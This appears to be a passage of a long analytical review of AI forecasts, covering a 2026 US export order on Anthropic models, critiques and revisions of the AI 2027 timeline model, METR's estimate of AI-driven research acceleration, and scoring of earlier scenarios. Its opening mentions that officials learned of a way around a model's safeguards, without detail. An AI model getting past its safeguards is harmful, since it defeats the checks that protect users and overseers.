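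The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models. To comply, the company switched the models off for everyone. The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models.

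In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations, according to Mitchell (2026), *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

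Schaefer counts the order as an event that *Europe 2031* had forecast only for 2029. The resemblance is looser than that:

| | Rule in the story, April 2029 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it affects | Countries, in three tiers | All foreign nationals, even inside America |
| What it limits | The amount of AI that most of Europe can buy | Any use of two models |
| Main reason | Scarce computing power and rivalry with China | A suspected way around safeguards |
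| Duration | Still in force in March 2031 | 18 days |
| AI companies' response | They complain only in private | Anthropic objects publicly |

An earlier step in the scenario matches real events more closely. By June 2027, an informal government review has delayed the best American cybersecurity models in Europe by two to six months. The real order came a year earlier, but it was much shorter and did not favour American customers at first.

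The order still supports the central worry of *Europe 2031*, because it showed that Washington was willing to cut off close allies within hours, which many Europeans might have doubted the day before. It is weaker evidence about whether America would keep such a rule for years. The quick reversal suggests that cutting off customers had costs, whereas in the scenario the companies sell the capacity to someone else.

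### Whether data centres on European soil would help

Europe 2031 mainly proposes building far more data centres in Europe, with American companies as partners, in return for guaranteed access to the best models. A 15% share in 2031 would be about 55 GW. Kaltheuner calculates that running this much continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's total electricity consumption in 2024. The specialized chips also lose their value quickly. If AI disappoints, or if cheaper models prove good enough, Europe will have spent heavily on equipment it does not need. Her strongest point is that the story leaves out what happens if Europe prepares for a danger that never comes, though it shows in detail what happens if Europe ignores a real one.

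Co-author Alex Petropoulos replies in ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* that the world can build only a limited number of data centres each year whatever Europe does, so the question is how many of them should be in America. Juijn would prefer European owners and sustainable power but no longer thinks that is feasible. He sees the American partnership as an interim solution while Europe builds its own cloud industry.

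Hosting the models in Europe probably would not protect its access to them. The June order concerned who could use the models, so a server in France would have made no difference. The rule in the scenario also depends on the customer's country. Kaltheuner notes that Washington imposes it as a routine decision during a shortage, and Europe has no guarantee of access if America will keep its promise only when doing so requires no sacrifice.

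Juijn argues that Europe could cut the power to American data centres, but only if they were in Europe. With 15% of the world's capacity there, the threat would be serious during a shortage. But cutting the power would also shut down the machines that serve most of Europe's own businesses, and European governments would have to agree to do it. In the scenario, they cannot even agree to restrict ASML's exports to factories in Arizona and its servicing of machines there.

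## How fast timelines are defended and attacked

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and the scenario's team published a computer model to support that date. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal explains the model's roughly 300 lines of code step by step before criticizing it.

### How the model reaches a date

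The model starts from AI's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on programming and AI research tasks. In early 2025 the best model could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% success. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters behind the model, went from there to a date in four steps:

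1. They chose the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the limits of METR's tasks.
2. They extended the trend to that threshold, starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance to an exponential curve, on which every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. They gave about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
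3. They added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
4. They shortened the total because AI would be helping with the research.

In a working year of 2,000 hours, 15 minutes has to double about 10 times to reach Jurkovic's threshold and just over 16 times to reach Lifland's. On the exponential curve this takes about 45 and 73 months. On the superexponential curve, n doublings take this many months:

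4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

That comes to 29 months for Jurkovic and 37 for Lifland. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 80 but are only eight months apart on this curve.

The research speed-up matters more. The simulation moves forward one day at a time. At the start, AI makes algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast as in 2024, and this factor rises as the superhuman coder gets closer. The model averages the factor with 1, because it assumes that better algorithms do not make computing power grow faster. Each simulated day therefore brings slightly more progress than the day before. In one of Lifland's original simulations, removing this effect delays the superhuman coder's median arrival date by four years.

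That simulation used a second method, which the team preferred. This method starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. It then extends time horizons to a lower threshold and adds time for several remaining gaps, such as working on larger, more complex software. By titotal's count, the time-horizon stage takes about 18 months and the other steps about 24. The forecasters estimated the gaps directly because nobody can measure them yet.

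Both methods draw most of their inputs at random from a range and repeat the calculation many times, which produces a spread of dates.

### What titotal found wrong with it

On the superexponential curve, doublings of the time horizon get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, regardless of its starting value or the threshold. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

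Lifland's main reason for the curve is that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems easier to him than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal doubts that this holds for AI systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Neither had measurements to support his position. Lifland's argument makes some acceleration plausible, but it does not support a figure of exactly 10%, which the original model treated as certain.

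The 11 historical data points were too few to determine the shape of the time-horizon curve. When titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

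He also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%. The team's write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fit had "informed" those dates.

The most embarrassing problem was a graph on the AI 2027 website that neither of the two methods had produced. It showed time horizons climbing along a steep curve to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander shared a version as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo posted that a new AI system was consistent with it, though he said it was much too early to tell. The caption gave 15% as the reduction in each successive doubling time, but the model used 10%. The first version also plotted the latest AI system at 30 minutes instead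 of 15 and left out the two oldest ones, which fitted badly. After titotal's questions, Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them.

A new system's result that fell on the line was evidence that time horizons were growing quickly, but it did not test the model.

### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo under titotal's post. They paid him $500 for the errors he had found, promised to correct the graph, and dropped one argument for the superexponential curve that actually counted against it. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland said that without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance of one by the end of 2027 would be much lower but still above 10%. He had already released a revised model, with medians of 2029 and 2030 for its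 two methods and a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027.

The two sides also disagree about what a model is for. Lifland would rather publish the "least bad" model available, with guesses for factors nobody has measured, and invite others to improve it. titotal wants a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to data before anyone bases life decisions on it. One commenter said a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Another, Gregory Lewis, suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's model very little weight.

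*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal in several places demands too close a fit to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* is closer to titotal's view. Its author had experimented with the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

titotal was right about most of the details, and the team conceded several of them. But a bad argument for 2027 is not an argument for 2040. Most of his six curves still reach a superhuman coder within about ten years, and he declined to give a forecast of his own. His advice was to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland said he basically agreed with this as far as timelines are concerned, but thought such plans hard to make without at least a rough idea of how likely each possibility is.

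### How the authors' dates moved

In April 2025 the authors considered roughly 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, while their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Later forecasts mostly concern narrower milestones.

| Forecast date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
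| April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November 2026 they and their co-authors all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Although SAR is a harder milestone than AC, Lifland's November forecast for SAR was at least two years earlier than his August forecast for AC.

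The dates first moved later. Kokotajlo attributed his 2025 change to better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the dates moved earlier again in April 2026. New measurements from METR led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings AC forward by about six months.

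*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. But it forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A forecaster can therefore accept the same data and expect a later date.

By August the team had largely come round to two of titotal's doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and that opinions about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In a simple version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the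 doubling time at five months and the uplift for AC at 20:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months

This gives AC in May 2028. The weak part of the calculation is its estimate of the current uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because the programmers who valued AI most were less willing to take part. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate was 4. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029.

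Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for AC. This agreement is somewhat encouraging, although the same people chose the assumptions behind each estimate.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline work, moved much less. In April 2025, its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2032. Its forecasters thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at the AI companies and government intervention would slow progress. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, written a year later, moves the median only to 2031. Its author was struck by how many events resembled the story, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and an AI model too good at hacking to release. A political dispute is rather weak evidence about research bottlenecks, so a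 small revision seems about right given the forecasters' reasons.

### METR's estimate and the 1.7x figure

The November change came mainly from one report. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models at about twice its historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors.

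The public part of the case rests on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

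METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Much of their evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

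Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds about 0.7. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

Speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since companies also train on more computing power. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if experiments and labour matter equally,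 the gain in labour must be roughly the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because easy discoveries also get used up faster. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of 12.

### What follows for the dates

Even the most aggressive version of the team's own model, Kokotajlo's from August, implied less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The team tried several quick extrapolations and a filtered version of the model that kept only the simulated histories matching the new figure.

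| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Model filtered for a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

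The rows agree fairly well, but nearly all depend on data from Anthropic, and several use the same estimate from METR. If that estimate is too high, most of the rows' dates will be too early. The filtered model also gives later dates when it must match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most histories that pass the first filter.

How far to trust the 1.7 depends partly on how far one trusted the model. Suppose Kokotajlo had fully believed his 4%. Suppose also that an investigation like METR's would arrive at such a figure half the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is real would then be:

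(0.04 × 0.5) ÷ (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

He would still think it unlikely. The team instead accepted METR's estimate and started looking for the fault in the model. That is sensible if they had never trusted the model much and METR had seen strong evidence it could not publish. But then the filtered version of the same model, which produces the earliest date in the table, doesn't deserve much trust either.

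The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. On that condition, Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. They hope that companies will pause, and they are trying to prevent the outcome they predict.

The date in AI 2027's title is again close to what its authors expect. But if SAR does arrive in 2027, that will do little to vindicate the original model. The authors abandoned its dates, replaced its method, and returned to 2027 because of a measurement that was very unlikely under the replacement.

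### The case against superintelligence in 2027

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the fast view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Sceptics differ over which of these claims they dispute.

Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind within two weeks of writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report has no bearing on whether SAR leads quickly to TED-AI. Getting better at law, medicine or management may require data that a company cannot collect by running experiments on its own servers. Evidence that Anthropic's researchers work faster therefore gives no reason for someone who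 already expected AI to stall between SAR and TED-AI to change their mind.

Tadepalli is right about the evidence. The opposing view is that a superhuman AI researcher would soon find ways to learn those subjects from less data, which is plausible, but no such system exists yet. He does overstate the target when he treats TED-AI as superintelligence, since an AI that matches the best human experts is not yet far beyond them.

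Tadepalli's other main argument is that METR's researchers ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experimental compute, the computing power companies use to test ideas before training a model. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual amount of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. In a second article, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates that accounting for experimental compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. With METR's figure of 1.9, the AI-driven speed-up would then be less than 1.45, rather than 1.7.

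Whether progress comes from better AI researchers or from extra compute matters for forecasts, even if AI also deserves credit for the compute because it made the compute worth buying. A company can copy a better AI researcher at little cost, but it has to pay for each additional chip, so growth that depends on buying chips will slow when the money or the chips run out. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how its experimental compute has grown.

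Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of how much AI helps them. These came from informal polls on Slack, where people reacted with emoji. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made researchers even 7 times as fast, the company could lose 91% of its experimental compute and break even:

7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 ≈ 1

By a similar calculation, it would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10–1.12.

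This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI's question offered GPT-5.2, an older model, as the alternative. The researchers therefore valued only the improvement since GPT-5.2, not the whole benefit of AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up is higher than the survey implies, though not by that much. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is wide, and informal polls are a poor reason to choose the upper end.

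He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up. Many people, including Tadepalli, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to pull ahead of it with better internal models, but Google's new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal AI should not have caught up. He acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead with unreleased models, but AI 2027 and Europe 2031 both depend on a leader whose advantage grows.

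### Feedback and adoption

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but does not expect an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Whether progress fades or accelerates depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to another 0.2 times as large, with no other source of progress. The total, 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, never exceeds 1.25 times the first improvement. If each improvement led to another of equal size, progress would continue indefinitely, and if each led to a larger one, progress would accelerate. Naam estimates that the loop is well short of producing equal-sized improvements, because ideas get harder to find and each further gain takes far more resources.

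Naam published in September 2026, six weeks before METR's report, and argued in part that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic. It does not refute his point about diminishing returns, since a company can speed up for a year by spending more and still face rising costs. But according to Lorica, METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Naam had acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

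titotal likewise said in 2025 that he was confident a "software-only singularity", an explosion driven by better algorithms without more hardware, would not work. He did not argue for this in his critique, and that is where the disagreement now lies.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, mainly dispute the speed of transformation. They expect AI's effects to take decades because people and organizations need time to change how they work, and industries where mistakes are dangerous adopt new tools cautiously. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which the whole economy changes within a year or two, and Citadel Securities raised a similar one against the Citrini memo. It is a weaker objection to an early date for SAR, because an AI company can use its own models as soon as they are ready, without waiting for hospitals or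 parliaments. Most of the decisive events in AI 2027 take place inside such a company.

### Views between the two sides

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the fast forecasters are moving in the right direction but that some have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if no one tried to slow down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

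He disagrees with Tadepalli about the step after SAR because he expects an automated researcher to build a TED-AI quickly. He also thinks METR's report should have changed fewer minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in the documentation for one of its models. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15–1.3 for the year. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead, so outside confirmation was still useful.

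The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he agrees with sceptics that current models have limits. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a commenter who used AI every day at work and had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel replies that he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them less productive. His forecast depends on future systems overcoming this weakness.

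The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, doubts that the timing is so important. He wrote in his introduction to the article that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) questions whether discussions of AI safety should centre on such an explosion. The timing is harder for scenario writers to ignore because their plots depend on it.

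### Which tests separate the sides

Defenders and critics of fast timelines often judge a timeline by how well its curve fits the past, but titotal's curves fitted equally well and gave completely different futures. Rising benchmark scores don't show which side is right either, because Naam, a critic of fast timelines, also expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. A stricter test is to compare events with AI 2027's predictions, and in August the AI 2027 team estimated that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. But most of the scenario's early progress does not come from AI doing research, so a good match in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen once it does.

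Other tests get different predictions from the two sides:

| Test | Fast view | Sceptical view | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of capability scores when experimental compute grows at its usual rate | Stays high or accelerates | Falls back | Unknown, because Anthropic has not published the compute figures |
| What researchers would give up to keep AI | Most of their colleagues or compute | A modest share | 30–40% at OpenAI, compared with having an older model |
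| Gap between the leading companies | Grows | Stays small | DeepMind has narrowed the public gap |
| Ability outside AI research | Follows soon after SAR | Lags for years | No SAR exists yet |

Researchers' willingness to give up staff or compute is perhaps the best of these to measure repeatedly, because the definitions of AC and SAR already rest on such a choice. A company could ask its researchers every few months how many colleagues they would give up rather than lose all access to AI. The answers would still be opinions, but people may exaggerate less when they have to say what they would give up.

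Outsiders cannot run most of these tests. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. In his account, the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. To judge the argument, readers therefore have to trust people with access or wait.

Some of the forecasts can be tested against each other at the end of 2028. If there is no SAR by then, the whole range of dates in the team's November table will have been too early, but FutureSearch's date for a superhuman coder will still be three years away. A deliberate pause in 2027 would invalidate the test, because the team's dates assume no such pause.

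## AI scenarios checked against what happened

To score a scenario, a reviewer must first break it into claims, decide what the vague ones mean, and choose something to compare the result with.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks the years 2022 to 2024 of Kokotajlo's first scenario claim by claim. The reviewer included anything that could reasonably pass as a meaningful prediction, which gave 35 claims. Some are precise, such as the estimate that the largest training run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Others are vague, such as "the hype is building" in 2022.

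A scenario's score depends on how the grader divides the text into claims. In one sentence about 2023, Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up much of Nvidia's chip output. If three details were right and one was wrong, a grader could record one partial success, or three successes and a failure.

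Safe predictions also raise a hit rate. To correct for this, the reviewer gave each claim 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, then multiplied the two. A correct claim scores between 2, if it was common knowledge in 2021, and 10, if no trend pointed to it. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. Someone who only repeated common knowledge would average 2, and someone who was right half the time about speculative claims of difficulty 3 would average 3. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 in an earlier study that used the same method, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

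The difficulty scores are the weakest part of this method, because the grader has to remember what seemed surprising before it happened. The reviewer spent about an hour on all 35 claims and mostly relied on intuition.

Using an AI to grade the claims did not solve the problem. The reviewer asked o3-mini, a small OpenAI model without web access, to find and grade the claims for 2022 and 2023. It found two that the reviewer had missed, but its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale of only two points. It also mistakenly graded a prediction about 2030. Newer models would probably do better, but grading would still require a judgment about what counts as hype.

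### What 2026 looks like, year by year

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The review's published totals of 8 unclear and 6 wrong claims are addition errors. The decline from year to year is to be expected, because each year of the story builds on the one before.

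Kokotajlo predicted that in 2023 AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. The reviewer counts this among his best predictions. Collier points out that training a leading model cost more than $100 million by then, and that OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023.

The 2024 chapter has the most mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the hype to fade and the chip shortage to ease as new factories opened. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but the reviewer thought only three could make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo also expected a lot of AI propaganda, and told Collier that he had basically been wrong about this. He had assumed that technology companies would keep steering political debate on their platforms and use AI to do it better, but many stopped trying.

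Some events came earlier than in the story. According to Astral Codex Ten, America restricted chip exports to China and an AI first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy, both in late 2022. The story dated the export restrictions to mid-2024 and the Diplomacy win to 2025.

Graders can disagree even about a short claim. Kokotajlo wrote that no models in 2024 would be substantially bigger than those of the year before. The reviewer ranks this among the three most impressive predictions, but Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed. Both verdicts are defensible because Kokotajlo never wrote how much bigger a model had to be to count as substantially bigger.

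Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2025 and 2026, but Kokotajlo went through both years with Collier in their 2026 interview. He had predicted that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. He had also predicted AI agents that browse the internet and work for long periods. Both came true, but he had expected companies to build the agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

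He called 2026 the year of the AI assistant and expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly. By his account, the number was already in the billions. He also thought assistants would play video games with their users. He had not worked out how expensive it is for a model to process video, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring.

The reviewer's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones and tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do, though he overestimated progress on chip factories. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that factories were only one case and that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society.

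### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

AI 2027 has more numbers, so its pace can be measured more precisely. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed their scenario predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI took until October, so the multiplier for valuation was 0.44.

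| Quantity | AI 2027 | Reality by the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% in mid-2025 | Well behind |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Depends on the curve | Depends on the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 |
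| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Higher than the later estimate | About the level assumed for the story's start | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar, except for the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss. The best score was about 72% in April and rose 2.5 points by the summer, while the team had expected a rise of 13 points. On OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, AI passed the 65% that the team had predicted for mid-2025, but the available score, 72.6%, is from the end of the year.

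The time horizon has two grades because the team had published the wrong curve, as titotal discovered. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a typical run of the original model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph. The 1.04 is the better test of the model, and the 0.66 of what the team told the public, because readers in 2025 saw the mistaken graph.

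The 0.17 for research speed-up, or uplift, is low mostly because the starting estimate was too high. If a coach thinks a runner is at kilometre 5 and expects her to reach kilometre 10 in half an hour, but she actually runs from kilometre 1 to kilometre 6 in that time, measuring from the coach's starting point credits her with only one of her five kilometres, a pace of 0.2. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project explains that the team estimated uplift before METR's 2025 study of programmers came out, and that AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had thought it did at the beginning. Kokotajlo thinks the grade is arguably too harsh. The lower uplift still matters for the scenario, because an AI that helps researchers less than expected has further to go before it can take over their work.

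The aggregate was about 65%, but it depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 gradable predictions, seven of them about computing power. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Across all 15 predictions weighted equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power achieves, not how much of it companies buy.

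That is a good reason, but it gives a lot of weight to uplift, which nobody could measure well. Changing one of the five category grades from 17% to 100% raises the average by about 17 points, so the 2025 data are compatible with a figure anywhere from about 60% to 85%. In a preliminary update in July 2026, the team raised its figure to about 75%.

The team also went through the text sentence by sentence and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were easy to get right, such as the leading company in *AI 2027* writing a document of rules for its model to follow, which *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges was already true at publication. The team credited others for being broadly right. For example, people did give coding agents more independence, but there was no sign that they did so mainly through Slack or Teams, as in the story.

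The most important qualitative error was in how the story depicted the race between companies. Its leader is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the team estimated the real gap at zero to two months. One reader asked which company was supposed to be leading, since different companies were ahead at different things. The reader also noted that customers were getting the best models only about a month after the companies' own staff, while the company in the story keeps a much better model to itself. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention this.

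Another reader objected to the grade for a prediction about biological weapons. The team had judged it on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. Anthropic raised its level because it could not rule out the danger, and that is weaker evidence than a demonstration that a model would help a terrorist.

### Turning a pace into dates

The multiplier can also shift the rest of the story. AI 2027 begins in April 2025, and its takeoff runs from about January to December 2027, or from month 21 to month 33. At a constant pace of 65%:

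21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or June 2029

The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the pace.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | February 2026, average of categories | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | July 2026, preliminary | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | February 2026, median of all 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
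| 90% | Top of the team's range in August 2026 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

At a lower pace, the takeoff starts later and lasts longer, taking 18 months at 65% pace compared with 12 in the story. The choice of average matters because the start date varies by nine months across the rows and the end date by more than a year.

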